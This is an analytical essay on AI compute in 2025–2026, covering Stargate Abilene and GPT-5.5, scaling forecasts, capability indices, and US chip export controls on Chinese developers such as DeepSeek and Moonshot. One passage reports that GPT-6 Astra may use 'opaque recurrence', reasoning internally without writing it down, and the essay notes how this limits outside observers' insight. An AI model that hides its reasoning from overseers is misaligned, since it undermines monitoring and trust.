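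Meta cannot reassign its chips freely. Taking them from recommendations could reduce its advertising revenue, and distance slows communication between chips. Chips in the same part of a data centre can exchange data in 1 to 10 microseconds, but a signal needs at least 500 microseconds to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre. Prometheus alone has 27 buildings on six campuses, one of which is 75 to 80 kilometres from the others. Kan and colleagues explain that Meta can keep pre-training within one region and spread reinforcement learning much more widely. Chips scattered across Meta's older data centres would therefore be more useful for experiments, reinforcement learning or inference than for one very large pre-training run.

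## Stargate Abilene, GPT-5.5 and the forecasts for 2026

After GPT-5's poor reception in 2025, many critics argued that AI progress had stalled even as companies bought more and more chips. At the end of that year, the blogger Martin Alderson replied in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that they were judging models trained on old hardware. He calculated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and thought most of this growth had not yet affected any public model. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it said it had trained at Stargate Abilene, its new data centre in Texas.

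### Alderson's sixfold increase

Alderson started with the bank Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many wafers TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would process each year with a packaging method that nearly all leading AI chips need. Wafers are the silicon discs that chips are made on. He guessed which chips each customer would order and how many fit on a wafer, then converted the total into exaFLOPs (here, 10¹⁸ calculations per second). The running total in the table starts from his figure of about 36 exaFLOPs for the end of 2024.

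| Year | Wafers | New computing power (exaFLOPs) | Running total (exaFLOPs) | Growth of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 370,000 | 25.7 | 36 | – |
| 2025 (estimate) | 670,000 | 65.2 | 101 | 2.8-fold |
| 2026 (estimate) | 1,000,000 | 122.6 | 224 | 2.2-fold |

Alderson calls this napkin maths, and the totals are far too low. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 99 exaFLOPs, so Colossus 1 alone had more computing power in 2025 than he estimates for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts all the AI chips deployed in late 2025 at about 20,000 exaFLOPs, about 200 times his total. Counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit calculations could explain only a factor of two.

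The growth rate is much more reliable, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out. Epoch AI's sales data show the world's stock tripling in 2025 and growing 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At 2.6-fold a year, the stock would grow 6.8-fold in two years, so Alderson's sixfold figure is, if anything, slightly low.

Alderson allowed at least a month for a finished chip to be running in a data centre, and at least six more for a model trained on it to be ready. Adding the delays that overheating and leaks had caused for the GB200, he estimated a total lag of about twelve months. On that estimate, the best models of late 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would have been trained on 2024 hardware. Opus 4.5 could already complete about half of the software tasks that take a person more than four hours, so he expected much more from models trained on later hardware.

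He overstated his case when he wrote that the computing power added in 2025 had not yet finished a training run. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released that December, partly on GB200 systems, and hardly any of those were running before 2025. He also gave the new capacity as more than 100 exaFLOPs for 2025 and more than 220 for 2026, but these are his running totals. The chips added in each year come to 65 and 123 exaFLOPs.

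A larger problem is that, if the lag is constant, a sixfold increase still on its way does not imply faster progress. Each further improvement from scale usually takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the pace depends on the factor by which the stock grows. In Alderson's own table, that factor falls from 2.8 in 2025 to 2.2 in 2026, even though the number of new chips keeps rising. His figures are a good reason to expect progress to continue, and that was enough to answer critics who thought it had stopped, but they give no reason to expect a sudden jump.

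World totals are also a poor guide to any one developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Alderson acknowledges that a rising share of chips will serve users. If a developer's stock of chips grew sixfold while the share used for research and training fell from 50% to 40%, compute for that work would grow 4.8-fold. He expects developers to recover some of the lost share by running reinforcement learning on inference chips when few people are using them.

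A commenter on the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives another reason to doubt a sudden jump. Developers need time to learn how to run much larger training jobs, and experiments on new hardware keep leading to better methods for years. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, improvement in methods would take two or three years to slow to half its rate. If so, a large data centre affects many models over several years, and its first model shows only part of the effect.

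### Two forecasts with dates

Vladimir_Nesov, whose forecast for GPT-4.5's generation was half right, had made a more specific prediction than Alderson's. Developers were then still moving from clusters of about 30,000 H100s to clusters of 100,000. He expected 1 GW training systems to follow, with visible effects in late 2026. Such a system could train a model with up to about 5e27 FLOP, some 60 times the compute used to train the models then in use. He estimated this increase by multiplying four factors: 3 for the move to 100,000 H100s, 5 for the increase from there to 500,000 chips, 2.5 for faster chips and 1.5 for longer training runs.

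*Slowdown After 2028*, published in spring 2025, applies the same calculation to Abilene. The site was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, each with a peak speed of 2.5e15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation for three and a half months, they could do about 4e27 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute might need 400 trillion tokens of data, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Developers could reuse each text several times, but a shortage of data was already a reason to doubt that OpenAI would use the whole site for one pre-training run.

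Josh You of Epoch AI was more cautious, telling Transformer in autumn 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Transformer doubted some people's claim that xAI had already reached that size. Epoch AI considered Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, the largest run so far. The 1e27 threshold was therefore only about twice the size of that run, and it was well below what Nesov thought Abilene could do.

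The two forecasts can both be right, because Nesov calculated what the hardware would allow, whereas You predicted how developers would divide it among training, experiments and users. According to Lee, the largest data centre in December 2025 could already do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. That is at least 4.3e26 FLOP a month, so a run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken less than two and a half months.

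### From construction to GPT-5.5

The data-centre company Crusoe began building at Abilene in mid-2024. Outsiders had trouble working out even how large the site would be. Bloomberg reported in early 2025 that it would have 16,000 GB200 chips by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Forum writers concluded that it was too small for training leading models, because Colossus 1 already had 200,000 chips. Crusoe then announced that the first two buildings could each hold up to 50,000 chips. The forum estimate rose to 100,000 to 128,000 chips for summer 2025 and 400,000 to 512,000 for 2026, which was six to eight times Bloomberg's figure for that year.

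Transformer described the campus as having just come online in autumn 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about 22 months after construction began. The hardware-to-release lag was about seven months counting from autumn, or up to ten if the first chips were already working in the summer. That is longer than the five and a half months for Grok 3 and shorter than the twelve for Meta's Muse Wonder.

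Six days after the release, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on GB200 systems. It also said that OpenAI had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. Most of that capacity can't have been running yet, because OpenAI had only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Anyone who treated its contracts as working hardware would have overestimated its compute several times over.

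GPT-5.5 may not have been the first model to benefit from the site. Nvidia said OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, entirely on GB200 systems, but did not name the location. Nvidia describes the model as combining the abilities of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so it may have started from the same pre-trained model as they did. If it did, "trained" would refer only to the later stages, because GPT-5.2 had relied partly on older Hopper chips.

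### Pre-training or post-training at Abilene

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 is just as vague, because it does not specify which stage of training took place at Abilene. Outsiders tried to work this out from rumours, prices and the model's knowledge.

On 11 March 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would become the best in the world. A press report on 24 March said that a model code-named Spud had recently finished pre-training. Together, these statements suggested that OpenAI had just pre-trained Spud at Abilene. GPT-5.5 came out a month later. One forum writer thought this was too soon for it to be Spud, and that OpenAI might have a second, larger model in reserve.

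The price suggested that GPT-5.5 itself was not enormous. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 and $25, but $25 and $125 for its restricted model Claude Mythos. The forum writer concluded that GPT-5.5 was probably about as large as the Opus models and smaller than Mythos. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so they are at best a rough guide to a model's size.

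Then Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud. The writer added a correction and now thought that OpenAI probably had no model as large as Mythos. In that light, Altman's remark about Abilene could easily have referred to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis said on 25 April that OpenAI had been doing reinforcement learning there.

GPT-5.5's knowledge seemed to stop around the end of 2024. GPT-4.5's stopped in October 2023, so GPT-5.5 was probably not GPT-4.5's pre-trained model with more post-training. OpenAI could have pre-trained GPT-5.5 during 2025 on older chips and moved it to Abilene once enough GB200 systems were working. But a knowledge cut-off gives only the earliest date pre-training could have ended. A developer can start later with old data, so the cut-off does not rule out pre-training at Abilene.

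Another participant questioned the assumption that post-training takes many months. A new model can learn from the answers of an older one that has already had extensive reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the final version of DeepSeek-V4 similarly, by training it on the output of several specialist models. GPT-5.5 could have learned from GPT-5.4 and been ready within weeks.

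The best guess is that much of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning was run at Abilene, but where the model was pre-trained is unknown. GPT-5.5 was therefore a weak test of Nesov's forecast. His figure of 4e27 FLOP assumed that the whole site would be finished and used for one pre-training run, but in early 2026 Abilene was incomplete and probably being used for other work.

### Models that wait for suitable machines

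Developers need new hardware for more than training. A developer can have a large model ready but lack enough suitable machines to offer it to everyone, so the release may depend on a data centre that was not used for pre-training.

The bottleneck is memory. To produce text, chips have to repeatedly read the model's parameters and the stored context of each request from memory. If the model is too big for one group of closely connected chips, the developer can spread it over several that work one after another, but each extra group makes users wait longer.

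A simplified calculation shows how much the GB200 changed. OpenAI's version comes in racks of 72 closely connected chips, and each chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Suppose that half of the memory holds parameters and half holds context. A request has to wait for the parameters in every rack, but only for its share of the context. With N racks in a row, one pass through the model takes:

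time per pass = 24 milliseconds × (N + 1) ÷ 2

That is 36 milliseconds for two racks and 48 for three. If users should get 80 tokens per second and each pass yields three tokens, a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds, so two racks are fast enough but three are not. Two racks have about 28 terabytes of memory, and half of that can hold about 28 trillion parameters at half a byte each. The same calculation for standard servers with eight H100s gives about 1.3 trillion. Real systems are slower, but the limit still rose about twentyfold in one hardware generation.

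Larger models can run on older servers, but slowly and expensively. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI lacked the chips to offer widely at launch, may have been an example. Reinforcement learning is also slow and expensive on older servers, because the model has to produce huge numbers of trial answers. This could explain why OpenAI moved GPT-5.5 to Abilene even if it had pre-trained the model elsewhere. It also means that a new data centre and a better model can appear together even if most of the training happened elsewhere.

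In spring 2026 a forum writer used this reasoning to predict that OpenAI might offer a model the size of Mythos by the end of the year, once it had enough of the newer GB300 racks. He suggested a price of about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same prices for the model OpenAI launched in September. The match is impressive, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size or which machines serve it.

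Access still varied. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI included Astra in its $20-a-month plan, whereas Anthropic reserved Fable 5.1 for plans starting at $100. Developers paid the same basic API prices for both models. Anthropic may have had fewer chips to spare, or it may have wanted more people to buy its expensive plans.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It said it was being especially careful because the model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders who see only the delay can't tell whether such precautions or a shortage of chips caused it.

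### Capabilities in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. If the new hardware had caused a jump in 2026, the best models should have scored clearly above this trend.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend at release |
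|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3–166.1 |

GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line, a score reached about six weeks earlier than the line implied. Its 90% interval runs from about 159 to 165, so the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also fitted the line to the best models up to Fable 5, so it is unsurprising that those models are close to it.

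GPT-6 Astra is a better test because it came out after the period used for the fit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166, almost exactly what the trend predicted. The scale shifts as Epoch AI adds data, but by a point or so at most for the models in both analyses.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top two places on the index. The trend line implies a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a range of about 164 to 174. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November, so newer scores are not strictly comparable with the old trend line.

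Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more sharply. The index measures how often human evaluators consider an AI agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

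The rise from 16.1% to 41.3% in five months overstates any acceleration. An agent gets no credit for work that is almost good enough, so a modest improvement can push many projects over the threshold at once. The odds of success are a fairer measure. They rose from 1:39 (one success for every 39 failures) to about 1:5 with Fable 5, and then to about 1:1.4 with Fable 5.2, doubling roughly every two and a half to three months in both periods. Progress on this index was extremely fast throughout the year, with little sign that it sped up when the new data centres opened.

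High scores also did not mean that the models could replace employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Alderson gave no date or score against which to test his forecast. He was right that progress would continue, contrary to critics who thought AI had hit a wall. But the best models stayed on the existing ECI trend, as expected if the lag is constant.

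GPT-6 Astra was a large advance on some tests and arrived in September, which appears to fit Nesov's timing. But it is hard to show that a gigawatt training system was responsible, because OpenAI has not said where it trained the model. Colossus 2 probably reached a gigawatt by June, but it has not yet produced Grok 5.

### Better hardware or better methods

Progress in 2024 is evidence that methods can matter more than hardware. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Global chip sales surged in 2023, so hardware could explain the change if its effect lagged by about a year. But in the following months developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models with much the same chips available, and the reasoning models advanced by 14 points a year while the others advanced by 6. Despite its huge pre-training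 run, GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

New methods also contributed a good deal to the 2026 models. Last Week in AI describes reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "opaque recurrence", which lets a model do some of its reasoning internally without writing it down. OpenAI says the model's written reasoning is still legible. If the reports are correct, outside observers could not credit the model's gains to hardware alone, even if they knew its training compute.

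GPT-6 Astra's gains were uneven. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model two months earlier. OpenAI had changed two settings in the software that runs the test. The score on the coding test DeepSWE rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. Lee likewise found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A larger pre-training run would probably have raised scores more evenly, so training aimed at particular skills is a likely cause of the biggest jumps.

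Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%. It could hardly have built a new data centre and trained a model there from scratch in that time. More post-training and a more efficient way of working are better explanations.

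The strongest evidence for scale comes from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Because the releases were so close, its researchers knew much the same methods when they made the two models. Fable 5 scored almost five points higher on the ECI, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, and nearly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the Fable models are larger. If so, new machines mattered for both training and serving them.

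A rough calculation gives hardware and methods about equal weight. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* assumed in its analysis of GPT-4.5 that better methods make compute four times as effective each year. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2- to 4.5-fold in 2025. If compute for final training runs grows at the same rate, methods account for 48 to 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But the fourfold figure was an assumption about pre-training, and GPT-5 showed that a developer can improve a model while shrinking its final run. The two causes are also hard to separate, because developers discover better methods by running experiments on their chips.

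To do better than this, outsiders would need to know how much compute the new models took, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions "big bets" in pre-training and reinforcement learning without giving their size. One forum estimate puts an Anthropic model of the Mythos class, and possibly GPT-5.5 or its successor, at about 1.3e27 FLOP. The estimate is based on the hardware the companies probably had, so it can't show what that hardware achieved.

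When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well on benchmarks as older models whose training compute is known. This is a sensible way to find models that may have crossed a threshold, but it can't show whether hardware or methods produced the high scores, because it assumes that better models used more compute.

You's forecast therefore has no clear result yet. By early 2026, 100,000 GB200 chips could have done 1e27 FLOP in about four months, so OpenAI probably had enough hardware for a training run of that size, but it is unknown whether it chose to do one. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That seems likely given how much OpenAI's stock of chips has grown, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

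The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a public question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. RAND will decide the answer mainly from Epoch AI's database and may also use estimates from other research organisations. The model must be published by 31 May 2027, so even a positive answer could come from a run that started after You's forecast had expired.

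## DeepSeek, Chinese models and the delayed effect of chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the development of Chinese AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had probably bought the chips it used for the model before the restrictions took full effect, so the release was weak evidence for some commentators' conclusion that the restrictions had failed. Later models and data centres are a fairer test of the policy, but the results are hard to interpret because Chinese companies also use chips abroad and learn from American models.

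### The controls and DeepSeek's chips

The first controls, from 7 October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, but only restricted chips that exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but about the same computing speed as the H100. On 17 October 2023, the US government replaced the connection-speed limit with one on computing performance relative to a chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The new rules banned exports of the H800 to China.

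DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, acquired 10,000 A100s before the first export controls. It reportedly later acquired 50,000 H800s, which it could buy legally until the second set of controls. The exact purchase dates are not public.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

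Nvidia's share price fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes much of the reaction to the low reported training cost, which suggested that the world would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### What the $6 million paid for

The famous $5.576 million cost figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training, which would have taken about 54 days on the cluster.

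DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, data and the purchase of the chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would have cost $51 million to $61 million. Final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai took 10% to 23% of research compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost $24 million to $56 million.

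The reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its 14.8 trillion training tokens required about 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total.

That saving was also close to the normal rate of progress. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about sixfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3 was a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

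### Heim's argument from the delay

Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at the think tank RAND, argued in late January 2025 that it was too early to call the export controls a failure. In an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang pointed out that effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the earlier rules allowed. Chinese companies were still using data centres from before the restrictions. They argued that the real test would come when the companies needed to expand or replace those data centres.

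This delay is longer than the usual lag between hardware and a model, because a company can keep using its old chips for years. If its stock stays the same while that of a competitor that started level triples every year, it has a third as much compute as the competitor after one year and a ninth after two. V3 came out 14 months after the second round of controls and needed only a small part of DeepSeek's reported stock, so even a halt to new purchases might not have prevented its release.

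Heim and Huang also expected the controls to affect how many users a company could serve more than they would affect any single training run. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to serve users, although Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are lower. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported their wider point when he said that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

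The weak point in Heim's argument is that it lacks purchase dates for DeepSeek's H800s. If DeepSeek smuggled in some of them after October 2023, V3 would be stronger evidence about enforcement than Heim allowed. But smuggling would only show that the government had failed to keep chips out. It wouldn't show that Chinese developers could do without them.

### The case that scarcity helped China

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues the opposite, that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. DeepSeek's engineers had to find more efficient methods because they couldn't solve problems by adding chips, as American companies could. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the methods and the hardware.

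*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better despite taking 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3. Epoch AI's estimates include even larger differences.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 133.1 |
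| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146.5 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than 1% of the compute, although the estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative. OpenAI had no comparable shortage of chips, but it trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with about as much compute as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B. Alibaba's model scored five points higher, with overlapping margins of error. A company with plenty of chips can therefore also train with little compute when it wants a small model.

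RAND disputes the scarcity argument, reasoning that small start-ups would lead the field if having less compute produced better ideas. A shortage also limits how many experiments a company can run, and DeepSeek may have needed its large stock of chips to discover its efficient methods. The evidence shows that Chinese developers were efficient, but it doesn't show that export controls were the cause.

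The two arguments lead to different predictions for later years. If Heim was right, Chinese developers should have run short of chips and fallen further behind as American data centres grew. If the controls mainly encouraged efficiency, Chinese developers should have kept up with the chips they had. Keeping up would not be enough to show which argument was right, because they might have done it with smuggled or rented American chips, so outsiders also need to know what hardware trained the models.

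### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro, the larger version, took 9.7e24 FLOP to train, three times as much as V3 but less than half as much as GPT-4 three years earlier. SemiAnalysis found that V4 Pro and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 both beat Meta's Muse Spark on most benchmarks, which favours the efficiency argument. But Kimi K2.6 scores below Muse Spark on the ECI, so the result depends on the choice of tests.

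It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, said that DeepSeek had used its Ascend chips for part of the training, but did not say which part. In a leaked talk with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that these could probably serve DeepSeek's paying users and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. He estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of about three of Huawei's newest chips in inference and eight to ten in large training runs, so it would make sense for a developer with both to reserve the Nvidia chips for training.

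DeepSeek may also have had newer American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If he is right, V4 doesn't show that Huawei's chips or old Nvidia chips are good enough.

There is better evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training. The delivery company Meituan said it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible and estimates the training compute at 1.0e25 FLOP, about the same as for V4 Pro. But LongCat performs well below the leading models.

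Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, got much closer to the frontier with Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about level with Claude Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks old. Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training took 2.4e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's total, but he had to guess how much text Moonshot used.

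Three days after the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly used up the capacity of its chips, as The Korea Times reported in *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). K3 was also slow, producing 33 tokens per second against 73 for Fable 5. As Heim and Huang had predicted, a Chinese company could train a strong model but struggled to serve it.

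The pause is only moderate evidence, because sudden demand causes shortages in the United States too. OpenAI limited access to GPT-4.5 even though it had far more chips than Moonshot. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of release, which would let companies elsewhere run the model on chips that Moonshot couldn't buy. A shortage of serving capacity may therefore reduce a Chinese developer's income more than it limits the use of its models.

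### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Data centres with Chinese chips offer a more direct way to measure the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), a report based on satellite images, estimates the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, from 170 MW of IT power. The report puts that at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but it is closer to 5% of the more recent figure of 1.5 million H100e for Colossus 2.

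Huawei started clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building began operating in June 2025. The site reached its present size in August 2026, exactly two years after the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records reached 80,000 H100e. xAI took just over four months to get 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1, though it used an existing building.

China's main obstacle is a lack of chips, not electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the report, explains that a Chinese site would have about 40% as much compute as an American one with the same power, because Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Huawei can't make enough chips, mainly because it lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chip output to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

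Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and also using Huawei chips. It estimates the site's capacity at about 123,000 H100e and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The largest American site passed 300,000 in June 2025. On these figures, the biggest data centres with Chinese chips are about two years behind the biggest American ones, which strongly suggests that the export controls have held back China's domestic hardware.

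Chinese companies also use foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026. Almost a quarter of this is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, and another fifth is smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at 2.8 million by two separate methods, but with confidence only to within a factor of ten. An outsider who looked only at sites such as Horinger would miss much of the hardware available to Chinese developers.

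### How far behind the models are

Several measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a reasonable measure of the gap between China and the United States.

| Measurement (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|
| ECI, counting models that may have caught up | 4 months |
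| ECI, counting only models with a higher score | 6 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The ECI figures are Epoch AI's averages for January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated versions of the scores. This test is generous, and the lag grows by two months if the open model's actual score has to be higher.

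The other figures come from a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks. It measures how long open models took to match each score set by a closed model. For example, R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after OpenAI released that model in September 2024.

Developers can't see the questions in the private benchmarks. A company can train its model to do well on public tests without improving it as much for other work, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. That probably explains most of the difference between the public and private results. Faults in the testing could also explain some of it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. The true gap is probably more than four months but may be less than ten.

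According to the forum analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Epoch AI also found an increase, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The increase is what one would expect if Heim is right, but it is small, and both analyses ended before Kimi K3 appeared.

All of these comparisons use public models. If American companies keep better models in reserve, the gap between the models that American and Chinese developers have is larger than these comparisons suggest.

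### Distillation and the missing months

China trails the United States by much less in models than in hardware. According to Institute for Progress estimates reported by ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind.

Better methods explain much of the difference, since Chinese developers can use them too. Suppose that American training compute grows 3.2- to 4.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's total stock did in 2025, and that better methods make it four times as effective each year. If both countries have the same methods, then:

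lag in years = log 16 ÷ log (growth in compute × growth from methods)

This gives 11.5 to 13 months. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Institute for Progress got a similar figure, about 13 months, and attributed the rest of the difference to distillation.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek openly used an early version of its R1 model to improve V3 in this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and the Chinese government has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

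A developer that learns from a competitor's model benefits from the experiments and training runs in that competitor's data centres. Part of a Chinese model's ability may therefore come from American chips that no Chinese company bought or rented. In that case, a good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed, and estimates of what Chinese developers can produce would be too low even if they were based on an accurate count of China's chips.

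Distillation has limits, especially for long tasks. Taboga explains that a model trained only to imitate another doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. American companies also hide most of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

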